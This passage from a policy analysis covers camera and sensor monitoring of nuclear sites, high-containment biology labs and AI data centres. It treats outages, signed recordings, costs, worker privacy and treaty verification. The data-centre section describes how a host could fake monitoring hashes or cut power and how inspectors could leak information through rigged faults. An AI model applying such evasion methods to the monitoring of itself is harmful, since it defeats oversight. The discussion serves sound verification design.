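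The compromise soon ran into trouble when an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021 damaged the cameras there. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reports that the agency could not recover the destroyed memory cards and that its director general, Rafael Grossi, had doubts about a missing memory unit. The attack could have destroyed the unit, or someone could have taken it.

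Some Iranians suspected that the attackers had hacked the cameras. Grossi called this absurd, because the cameras were tamper-proof and had no way to transmit data once the agency had installed them. The lack of transmission protected Iran against spying, but it also left the only recording in the building, where an explosion could destroy it.

Servicing the cameras also required diplomacy. In September 2021 Grossi said at a press conference that inspectors would repair cameras in Iran "in the coming days", according to Iran International's *Director General of the Agency* (2021). Iran did not authorise new cameras at Karaj until December, after what an Iranian news site called "judicial and security checks" on the damaged ones (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera*).

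In June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran, which responded by disconnecting 27 cameras. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) reports that "forty-something" others stayed in place. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the 2015 deal, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA had already lost some data and reported that it could no longer reconstruct a complete record of Iran's production of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows, since February 2021. The surviving recordings could still have helped it check whether Iran's figures were plausible.

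Inspectors continued to visit Iran's declared nuclear sites almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked several of them. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, at the time of the attack. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. A year later the agency could not say where any of it was, although satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored 60% enriched uranium.

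The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant but could not enter Iran's other sites, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In a report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran had also ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances" (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*).

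If inspectors returned tomorrow, they could recover more of their lost knowledge about Iran's uranium than about its centrifuges. They could weigh whatever uranium Iran showed them and compare it with the 2025 figure. They have no recent figure for centrifuges because they have not been inside the workshops since February 2021. Iran could have made anywhere from a few hundred machines to many thousands since then.

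Better equipment would not have prevented most of this. In Ukraine, which is also at war, the IAEA says remote monitoring helped it maintain continuity of knowledge at sites that inspectors had difficulty reaching. The agency is judging its own work, but the comparison suggests that a host's cooperation matters more than camera quality.

### Repairs inside a sealed laboratory

A camera that takes a few minutes to replace in an office corridor is harder to reach in a BSL-4 laboratory. The technician needs training in working in a pressurised suit, or has to wait until staff have decontaminated the room. In the United States, she may also need an escort if she lacks federal approval.

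The laboratory's scientists could do the repair, with the technician giving instructions from outside. This is quicker, but the people being recorded would then handle the camera. The monitor could reduce the risk of tampering by watching the repair through a second camera and checking the seal on the new camera at the next inspection.

The equipment also has to survive decontamination. Laboratories treat rooms with chemicals such as hydrogen peroxide vapour or formaldehyde gas, which can get into a badly sealed camera and damage it. Anything that leaves the laboratory must be decontaminated too, and a memory card might not survive the process. Each cable needs an airtight seal where it passes through the wall to avoid disturbing the laboratory's controlled airflow.

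The simplest way to make maintenance easier is to keep as much equipment as possible outside the laboratory. A camera can film through a sealed window, with its battery and recorder in the corridor, where a technician can reach them without a protective suit. For a close view of a bench, the laboratory may need a sealed camera inside, connected by a single cable to a recorder outside. If the laboratory installs a spare beside each important camera from the start, it can delay replacing a failed one until it next closes for maintenance.

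Wireless cameras would not require a hole in the wall, but an outsider can disrupt a radio signal more easily than a cable. *A Double-Edged Sword*, a review of security research by Soro, Potter and colleagues, warns that intruders could interfere with networked laboratory cameras in general, though it acknowledges that evidence from high-containment laboratories is limited.

All this costs least when it is planned before the laboratory is built. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* argues that nuclear designers who plan for monitoring from the start reduce the risk of costly alterations later. An architect could include spare sealed cable ports in a new BSL-4 laboratory. But most high-containment laboratories are already in use and would have to install cameras during a shutdown.

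### Power, networks and foreign devices in data centres

A data centre is much easier to enter, but the host controls its electricity and usually its network. A battery can keep a camera recording through a power cut, and the inspectors can have their own communications line. The host could still disconnect either one. Inspectors cannot prevent an interruption, so they need to notice it quickly.

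In Cankaya's design for monitoring a rival's AI chips, inspectors would notice if the host shut down their network taps, because the taps would stop sending out hashes. To hide the shutdown, the host would have to make the taps produce convincing false hashes, which is much harder than unplugging them.

Governments could go further and require the chips to stop whenever the monitoring stops. A cheat would then gain nothing by cutting the power to a camera. But a faulty sensor or a hostile inspector could halt a data centre worth billions of dollars. Few governments would accept this for computers that their armed forces or hospitals rely on. A grace period of a few hours would make the rule easier to accept, but it would also allow short unmonitored runs.

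The two sides would also disagree about whose devices to install. The host may fear that a foreign camera is a spying device, as some Iranians did after Karaj, while the inspectors may fear that a camera supplied by the host will leave things out. A host that examines a foreign camera before installation could also alter it.

One way around this is for the inspectors to bring ten identical cameras. The host picks one at random for them to install immediately, then takes the other nine apart. If the inspectors had bugged one of the ten, the host would have a 90% chance of taking apart the bugged one.

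This works only if the host can recognise a bug. Cankaya cites research in which a change to a chip's chemical make-up during manufacture created a hidden weakness that inspectors would almost certainly miss, even with an electron microscope. He would have each side rely on its own computers, and would also build each monitoring device from several simple units from different suppliers that check one another's results.

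In Cankaya's design, a result leaves the building only if both sides' computers agree, so the inspectors could leak a "yes" or "no" by rigging their computer to fail. Each signal would carry very little information compared with an AI model, which may take up more than a trillion bits, but 20 would be enough to pick out one item from a list of a million. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults are acceptable and investigate if there are more. This limit would guard against spying by the inspectors as well as cheating by the host.

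### Can a recording be forged?

A camera can protect its recordings by digitally signing a hash of each minute of video with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key could have made it. If somebody later alters even one frame, the signature will no longer match the video. If each minute's signature also covers the hash of the previous minute, the check will also reveal whether anyone has removed a section from the middle.

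The camera's own clock is weak evidence of when it filmed something, because someone could reset it. Instead, the camera can send the hash of each minute of film to an outside body as soon as that minute ends. This proves that the film existed by the time the hash arrived. To prove that the film is not older than claimed, the outside body can send the camera a fresh random number every minute, which the camera includes in what it signs. Nobody could have signed the film in advance, because the number was unpredictable.

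A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so sending one per minute takes about 46 kilobytes a day. The hashes reveal nothing about the scene, so a laboratory that refused to send film abroad might agree to send them. It could still refuse to show the film, but it could not show an altered version without being found out.

If the cameras at Karaj had sent out hashes of their recordings, the IAEA could have proved that a recording had existed up to the moment of the attack, but it could not have watched the recording without a copy stored elsewhere. That copy could be encrypted so that opening it required two keys, one held by the host and one by the monitor. The evidence would then survive an attack on the building, though the host could still withhold its key.

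All of this depends on the key staying secret. A tamper-indicating housing helps, because a thief would probably have to open it to reach the key. Using cameras from several independent makers also helps, because one flaw is less likely to affect all of them. If a forger had a 5% chance of defeating each of three unrelated cameras, the chance of defeating all three would be one in 8,000, but it would rise to 5% if all three used the same flawed chip.

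A signature proves which camera made a recording and helps to prove when, but it cannot prove that the scene wasn't staged. Even a perfectly secure camera will record a tube with a false label or an actor pretending to carry out an approved experiment. In the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, such a camera would have produced authentic footage of rows of fake servers.

Monitors have to test this in other ways. Without warning, they can pick a few servers to switch on or a few tubes to culture. They can also phone the laboratory at a random moment and ask someone to turn off a particular light, which shows that the video is live and that the camera is in the expected room.

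### What should happen after an outage?

The rule should require a check after every outage without presuming that anyone has cheated. The operator would report the failure at once and bring the monitored work to a safe stop. In a biology laboratory, staff would close and store the cultures before leaving, and someone would still feed the animals. Work could resume once a spare camera was running or an independent observer had arrived.

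The monitor would then check whatever could have changed during the gap. This is easy for some objects, but for others no later check can show what happened in that time.

| What the camera was watching | Check after the gap | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An idle fermenter | Inspect the seal and the machine's record of running hours | Very little, if both are intact |
| A freezer of pathogens | Compare the lock record with the inventory and count the vials | Whether someone took a trace of material and left the vial |
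| A room of AI chips | Count the chips and test a random sample | What the chips computed during the gap, unless another record shows it |
| A workshop making controlled parts | Compare purchases of raw material with declared output | How many parts left the building |

For the last three, the monitor should decide in advance the longest gap it will accept, based on how quickly something irreversible could happen. Grossi spoke of three or four weeks in Iran. For a freezer containing a pandemic virus, the limit might be a few minutes, after which the laboratory would need a guard at the door.

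Repeated outages deserve more suspicion, but they can also happen by chance. Suppose an honest laboratory averages two unexplained outages a year, and they occur at random. It has about a 1.7% chance of six or more in a given year. If a regulator monitors 60 such laboratories, an average of about one a year will reach six by chance. Six outages in a year would therefore justify a surprise inspection, but not a penalty.

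The timing of outages is often better evidence of tampering than their number. If a freezer camera is down 1% of the time at random, there is only about a 0.4% chance that two or more of the next ten freezer openings will fall within an outage. The monitor should still look for an innocent explanation, such as staff knocking the same loose cable each time they move boxes in or out of the freezer.

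The investigation may not always be able to establish whether the cause was technical error or malice, which Cankaya argues it must do. Nobody has publicly settled what happened to the missing memory unit at Karaj, and always requiring a verdict would push investigators to guess. It would be safer to allow a third finding, "unexplained", that automatically triggers more frequent inspections for about a year.

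### Who pays for repairs?

Cameras are cheap. The United Nations (2025) published a member state's rough estimate that a steerable security camera costs $300 to $2,500 and lasts five to seven years. If a regulator had 3,000 cameras and replaced each every six years, it would buy 500 a year for at most $1.25 million. Cameras with sealed housings and secret keys would cost more. If each camera needed half a day of servicing a year, the regulator would need about seven full-time technicians, before counting travel and the time it takes to enter a high-containment laboratory.

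International monitoring costs far more and has less secure funding. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its extra monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, including inspectors and equipment. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million, and in August 2025 pledges ran only to the end of January 2026. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification*, the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while new capabilities depend heavily on outside support. The agency expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment will cost more than its members have usually contributed.

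If a laboratory paid for each repair itself, it could save money by delaying, or choose a contractor who would do as it asked. It would be better for every licensed laboratory to pay a fixed annual fee, which the regulator would use to hire technicians and buy parts. Smaller public laboratories might need a subsidy, since many already struggle to pay for upkeep. Under an international agreement, member governments could share the cost through compulsory contributions, so one country could not stop repairs by withdrawing a donation.

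An operator that deliberately damages a camera should pay for the repair and the inspection that follows. Charging for accidents would be a mistake, because a technician who knocked a camera off its bracket would then have a reason to put it back and say nothing. The annual fee should cover accidental damage that staff report promptly.

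## Whose privacy and secrets are at stake, and who may watch?

Nearly everything a laboratory camera records is innocent work. Workers lose privacy when they are recorded, and companies risk exposing their trade secrets. A thief or terrorist could learn from the footage, and whoever controls it gains power over the people in it.

### How filming affects workers

In 2022 the psychologist Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples of workers in other workplaces and found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress and no better performance. But employers usually monitor staff to raise output, so this is weak evidence about cameras meant to keep a virus inside a building.

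Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School ran an experiment in a Chinese mobile-phone factory where managers could see every production line. He put curtains around some of the lines, and their output rose by 10% to 15%. Workers on the open lines had been hiding their own improvements to the official method because hiding them was easier than explaining them. In a laboratory, a monitor may need to catch unofficial shortcuts with a pathogen. But if supervisors punish every departure from the rules that they see on film, staff will learn to hide questionable steps from the camera.

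Staff may also stop reporting mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff make 100 minor mistakes a year and report 80 of them, and cameras reveal a tenth of the rest. The supervisor learns of 82. If fear of punishment cuts reporting to 60, the same cameras reveal four of the other 40, and the supervisor learns of only 64. The cameras would have to reveal half of the unreported mistakes to bring the total back to 80. An employer should therefore promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly.

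Cameras are less likely than a two-person rule to make people rush, since no colleague is waiting in a pressurised suit for them to finish. Cameras can also protect workers, for example by showing that a technician followed the procedure and the equipment failed. Whether they would drive scientists away, as Gronvall feared, probably depends largely on who watches and what they may do with the footage.

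### What the law allows

European law restricts workplace filming more than American law does. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a lawful reason to film, must tell staff about it and may collect only what that reason requires. Consent is rarely enough, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. A government could provide the lawful reason by passing a law that requires cameras, but that law would have to be proportionate.

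Two cases at the European Court of Human Rights suggest limits on filming people at work. In 2017 the court ruled for two professors in Montenegro whose university had filmed their lecture halls, because there was no evidence that people or property there were in danger. In 2019 it accepted hidden cameras at a Spanish supermarket, where the manager had good reason to suspect theft and filmed the tills for ten days. A BSL-4 laboratory could demonstrate danger far more easily than a lecture hall, but permanently filming everyone who works there is a much greater intrusion than filming supermarket tills for ten days.

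No general US federal law stops private employers from filming ordinary work areas. Recording speech is legally riskier because wiretapping laws apply. Employers also may not use cameras to spy on union activity.

A US regulator seeking the film would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Officials can inspect businesses in some closely regulated industries without a warrant, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress could make access to film a condition of permission to hold select agents, but the courts would probably then have to decide how much access Congress could require.

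Research institutions also set their own rules. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, advises staff to use each camera for one purpose if possible, put up notices, restrict who can watch, and consider switching a camera off if someone asks. Staff should avoid seeming to monitor employees' behaviour, and only a designated group can approve the use of recordings to investigate wrongdoing. Caltech's *Guidelines for Using Cameras in Research* ban research cameras from private offices and allow sound recording only if the research needs it and the researcher has prior approval. Researchers must also remove passers-by from any recordings they publish.

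Berkeley Lab's advice would need changing for default monitoring, because a safety camera over a bench is there to monitor behaviour, and a worker who could have it switched off could evade it. The one-purpose rule would carry over well, since it would stop managers from using biosafety footage to time lunch breaks.

### Trade secrets and dangerous footage

A drug company's secret might be the temperature at which it grows a cell line, the order of its purification steps, or the fact that it is working on a particular disease. A camera at the door reveals little of this, but one close enough to check whether someone has killed a culture, like the ones the CDC tested, could reveal a great deal. Safety reviewers and competitors would therefore often find the same view most useful.

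How Iraqis received UNSCOM's inspectors depended on the type of site. Yang found university scientists cooperative and willing to discuss their pathogens, methods and results. Factory owners complained that inspections interrupted production of milk and fruit juice. The tensest visits were to places Iraq had declared sensitive, such as the air force headquarters, where almost 100 inspectors spent a whole day. University scientists generally expect to publish their work, so they have less to lose from an inspection than a company or an army.

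Footage can be dangerous even if no company objects to sharing it. Written methods leave out much of what experienced scientists know from practice, such as how vigorously to shake a flask or what a healthy culture looks like, and film can capture some of this. Film of an experiment that made a virus more transmissible could therefore be valuable to an attacker, though film of someone moving boxes between freezers would teach them almost nothing about biology. Either kind of film could also show where the guards stand, which freezer staff open most often and when the room is usually empty.

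A central archive would concentrate these risks in one place. In 2021 hackers gained access to about 150,000 cameras managed by Verkada, an American company, including some in hospitals and jails. The imagined programme of 60 laboratories with 50 cameras each would hold 3.2 million hours of film if it kept everything for 45 days, and 184 million if it did so for seven years. Keeping film for seven years might have helped the anthrax investigators, but it would also give a thief far more to steal.

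The most valuable secrets in AI laboratories are files, such as a model's weights, which video of a data centre would not reveal. But a camera behind a researcher's desk could record code, passwords or a research plan on the screen. Companies therefore have good reason to resist cameras in offices, where video adds little to what computer logs already record.

### Can monitoring stay narrow?

Critics of monitoring fear mission creep, the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Footage collected to prevent leaks could also show which scientists talk to a union organiser or a journalist. The police might want it to investigate an ordinary theft, and an intelligence service might want it to learn what foreign visitors were working on.

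Singapore's government promised to use data from its COVID-19 tracing system only for contact tracing, but disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. Individual officials also misuse their access. Garfinkel (2018) mentions that staff at the US National Security Agency had a slang word, LoveInt, for looking up partners and former partners.

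In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, and had used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. Any government asked to accept foreign cameras in its laboratories can cite this case as a reason to refuse.

Supporters of monitoring reply that narrow legal limits can hold, and Germany's motorway toll for lorries is good evidence of this. German law forbids using toll data for anything but the toll. Police hunting a lorry driver who had spent years shooting at other vehicles on motorways could not use the toll cameras, even though doing so might have led to an earlier arrest. They set up their own number-plate readers and caught him in 2013.

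Germany had put its limit into law, while Singapore had relied mainly on a promise. After the disclosure, Singapore's parliament passed a law restricting police use of the tracing data to seven categories of serious crime. This allowed police less access than their old powers had, but more than the original promise. Later lawmakers can repeal a limit, so deleting film early gives stronger protection than any rule about its use. An abused laboratory system would affect far fewer people than universal surveillance.

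### Secrecy and the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have argued for more than 30 years about how much secrecy to give up in order to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto the request. When Russia sought an investigation of the United States and Ukraine in 2022, only China voted with it.

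In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts examined 21 measures that might help verify compliance. Some, such as studying scientific publications or satellite pictures, could be done from abroad. Others, including interviews, sampling, medical examinations, and continuous monitoring by instruments or resident staff, required access to the site. The instruments would have included video cameras. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some could be useful in combination.

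Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the draft relied on declarations, short visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, with no permanent cameras. The United States rejected it in July 2001 and, as Yang recounts, proposed in December that all negotiations end.

The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the draft would not make cheating much easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Both objections had some merit. By Yang's own estimate, a factory can switch from banned to ordinary production within 48 hours, which suggests that a cheat could prepare for a visit announced in advance. An honest vaccine company would still have to show its plant to foreigners.

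Fixing either problem would have tended to worsen the other. Longer visits, unrestricted sampling or permanent cameras would have made cheating harder to hide but exposed more secrets. Many other governments, including American allies, thought an imperfect protocol was better than none. The United States also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 newspapers revealed that its agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts to test how easily terrorists could do the same. Inspectors could easily have mistaken that plant for a violation.

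### How managed access works

The usual compromise is managed access, under which a site can shield its secrets as long as it answers the inspector's question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit what inspectors test samples for, and let them enter only some rooms, which they pick at random. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

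Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a company has grown anthrax in a fermenter. The company covers the control panel, which shows its secret settings, and lets her swab the inside of the tank. A machine on site tests the swab only for anthrax DNA and gives a yes or no. She gets her answer without learning which strain the company uses for its product.

With a fixed camera, the company and the monitor can similarly agree to permanently black out part of the picture, such as a computer screen. A seal on the camera shows whether anyone has moved it afterwards. This is practical for a freezer or an idle machine, but harder at a workbench, where the secret step and the dangerous step may be the same.

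Managed access also gives a cheating host an excuse to restrict inspectors. If one of a site's 20 rooms contains forbidden work and inspectors may choose five at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it. Five such visits would raise the chance to 76%, but only if the work stayed in the same room. The host can also claim that a suspicious cabinet holds a trade secret. Inspectors must then judge whether the evidence offered instead of access is good enough, and governments will probably disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed in 2001.

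### The convention in 2026

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. It made modest progress on the final day of its February 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

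CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the next meeting, in August. By the end of the meeting, delegations had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, some of it only in informal talks. But provisional agreement means little, because governments can drop every agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

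On verification, the draft proposes only a further working group, open to all members, to discuss possible arrangements, so adopting it would not send inspectors or cameras anywhere. In August, delegations were still arguing about what the group should discuss and whether the arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about binding arrangements, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every member. A Dutch diplomat brokered a compromise on most of the group's list of topics.

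UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the group's final session for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questioned whether the group had made enough progress by August to finish on time. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that the process could collapse without an agreement. The group's chairman wanted the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because the following one is not until 2032.

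Responsible Statecraft reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". This appeared to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) argues that governments should stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the political opening.

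Fluegel's advice makes sense as diplomacy, but the missing details would determine whether such a system could work. An AI system could compare governments' declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite pictures, much as UNSCOM's analysts did by hand. To monitor work inside a laboratory, it would need film, logs or samples from there, and governments would have to agree to hand them over. They would also have to agree on who built the system and who could see its data, which would raise the same disputes over secrecy as a human inspectorate.

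SIPRI suggests a more modest use of AI within national oversight. Software could search a laboratory's records for unusual access or mismatched sample logs, and tamper-evident records could show if anyone had altered an entry. These tools would help a regulator that already had a right to the records. SIPRI acknowledges that balancing traceability against protecting commercial information remains a key challenge.

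### Less intrusive designs

A monitoring body can reduce the harm from filming by collecting less or by making the footage harder to view, but each method involves a tradeoff.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Film only hands and equipment | Faces, conversations and most of the room | The monitor needs another record to identify the worker, and can miss a theft outside the picture |
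| Store film on site | Trade secrets, and the public if hackers attack a central archive | The laboratory can destroy or withhold the film |
| Open film only for a stated cause | Nearly all innocent work | Nobody notices a breach in time to stop it |
| Let software screen the film | Most film from human eyes | False alarms, missed breaches and software that staff may not trust |
| Split the key among several holders | Everyone, against misuse by one official | Delay, and the risk that a holder refuses without good reason |

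Opening film only for cause would protect privacy the most. Suppose the 60 laboratories had 100 incidents a year, and investigators watched two hours of film from each of three cameras after every incident. They would see 600 of the year's 26 million hours, or about 0.002%. This would suit accident investigation, but it would be a poor way to detect a theft that nobody had noticed, because no incident would justify opening the film.

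Aviation has a similar arrangement. American investigators listen to the cockpit voice recorder after a crash, but federal law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release the recording, though it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. Even so, pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras, so strong protection may not be enough to win over laboratory staff.

With automated screening, people would watch more of the footage, but still only 120 of each day's 72,000 hours, or one hour in 600, at the false-alarm rate assumed earlier. The EU's AI Act would further limit European employers. It treats software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, and it bans software that infers their emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

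A computer can split a key into parts that are useless on their own. Suppose the key is the number 7. The computer draws a line on a graph that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step, so its height is 10 at step one, 13 at step two and 16 at step three. The laboratory, the regulator and a staff representative each receive one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One of them alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

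The number of holders who must agree matters a good deal. Suppose three holders decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one.

| Who must agree | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

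Two out of three is a sensible choice on these numbers. The protection would be much weaker in a country whose government could pressure all three holders, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

### Can technology improve both privacy and accountability?

Garfinkel argues that debates about surveillance focus too much on how much privacy to trade for security, and too little on technology that could reduce the trade-off. His example is a police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb. Opening the bag reveals everything in it, while a perfectly accurate sniffer dog would reveal only whether there was a bomb. The owner would also know that the officer had used a dog, and could hear whether it barked.

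Software could screen laboratory film and raise alarms, but it makes many mistakes, and the scientist on film cannot tell when it has raised one. The monitoring body would therefore have to give staff a log of every alarm and every time a person watched the film. Garfinkel notes that software is easier to audit than people are, since an auditor can read its code and measure its error rate. Modern AI systems are harder to audit than other software because their code reveals little about why they flagged a particular clip.

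Some of his examples avoid collecting the data. If a robber strikes three banks, police might normally take the phone records from towers near all three and look for a number that appears in each. In 2014, researchers described a way to run this search on encrypted records, so that police learn only the numbers common to all three. The same method could help if vials disappeared from three laboratories with 200 staff each. Investigators would learn who had access to all three, perhaps one or two people, without seeing the other names.

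A related method compares companies' private accounts and reveals only the entries that do not match, such as a purchase without a corresponding sale. Garfinkel believes that Estonia has used it to find tax fraud. A monitor could use it to compare what suppliers sold with what laboratories declared, without seeing anybody's ordinary purchases. UNSCOM found Iraq's missing growth medium through the same kind of comparison, but without this privacy protection. SIPRI describes a simpler system already in operation, in which SecureDNA, a Swiss-based consortium, screens orders for synthetic DNA without disclosing customers' research to third parties.

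Garfinkel also cites 2016 work on mathematical proofs that officials are following an approved rule, even if the rule stays secret. A regulator could prove that it chose laboratories for inspection by the agreed method without revealing the method to people who might want to evade it.

He expects such techniques to help with arms control too, by letting countries check compliance with an agreement while exposing fewer secrets. Cankaya's design for AI data centres follows this approach, since little more than a pass or a fail leaves the building. The approach is harder to apply to biology, where someone has to turn the contents of a tube into data before a computer can protect them. The techniques also don't prevent false records, such as accounts in which both buyer and seller leave out a purchase. Legal limits on what people search for are still necessary, because a program that finds names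 common to three freezer logs could also find names common to three union meetings.

### Who should be allowed to watch?

Each watcher would need a different amount of access, and could misuse it in different ways.

| Watcher | Reasonable access | Main danger | Most useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Close film of procedures with dangerous material | Punishing staff, or burying evidence against the institution | Use film only for safety and security, with a copy the employer cannot alter |
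| National regulator | Film after an incident or alarm, and a small random sample | Passing film to other agencies | A legal ban on other uses, early deletion and a log of every viewing |
| Foreign inspectors | Partly covered views, watched on site, and yes-or-no test results | Spying for their governments | Managed access |
| The public | Inspection reports and figures on outages and viewings | Harassing staff, or learning dangerous methods | No live film |

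The employer can watch with the least loss of secrecy, because it already knows its own trade secrets. It also has the most power over the people on film, so staff may fear it more than a distant regulator. One answer is to show the footage to the employer's safety officers but not to its personnel managers. A regulator should keep its own copy or hold part of the decryption key, since the employer may itself be under suspicion.

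Foreign inspectors have no power over workers' careers, but a company or army may see them as agents of a rival, a reasonable fear after UNSCOM's experience. Letting them watch footage inside the laboratory and leave with only their notes would reduce the risk, but they could not spend weeks studying it.

Letting anyone watch a laboratory's cameras can cause disputes, as it did at HeatSync Labs, a community workshop in Arizona. HeatSync is not a high-risk laboratory, and its cameras were there for convenience, for example to let members check whether a laser cutter was free before travelling. The board announced in *A Path Forward on the Lab Cameras* (McGee, 2025) that it had switched off all the public feeds while members looked for a permanent solution.

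One member said the cameras had once helped him find a collaborator he could not reach by phone. Another time, someone he was avoiding saw him on the feed, came to the workshop and slapped him on the back. Another member reported that the cameras had helped someone stalk her. A third argued that remote viewing makes stalking much easier, because a stalker no longer has to keep visiting to find out who is there. He also suspected that the old, blurrier cameras had caused less trouble, and that the problem had grown when the workshop had to replace at least one.

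Members had earlier voted clearly to keep the cameras, but the vote did not settle the matter for those who felt unsafe. Their proposals included delayed snapshots, feeds only during public opening hours, and software that would send out people's outlines instead of pictures. That software already ran on a computer in the building. A member with experience of the system warned that someone might still reach the original video another way, so the workshop would have to isolate the cameras from the internet. Others suggested signs, which people had proposed for years but never made.

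McGee wrote that any new feed would need a formal proposal and a binding vote. One member asked the workshop to reconsider why it needed the cameras, since a sign-up sheet or a simple switch could show whether a machine was in use. A regulator could likewise ask why a laboratory needs each camera. If a lock record and a seal can show that nobody has opened a freezer, a camera that also films everyone who walks past may not justify the loss of privacy.
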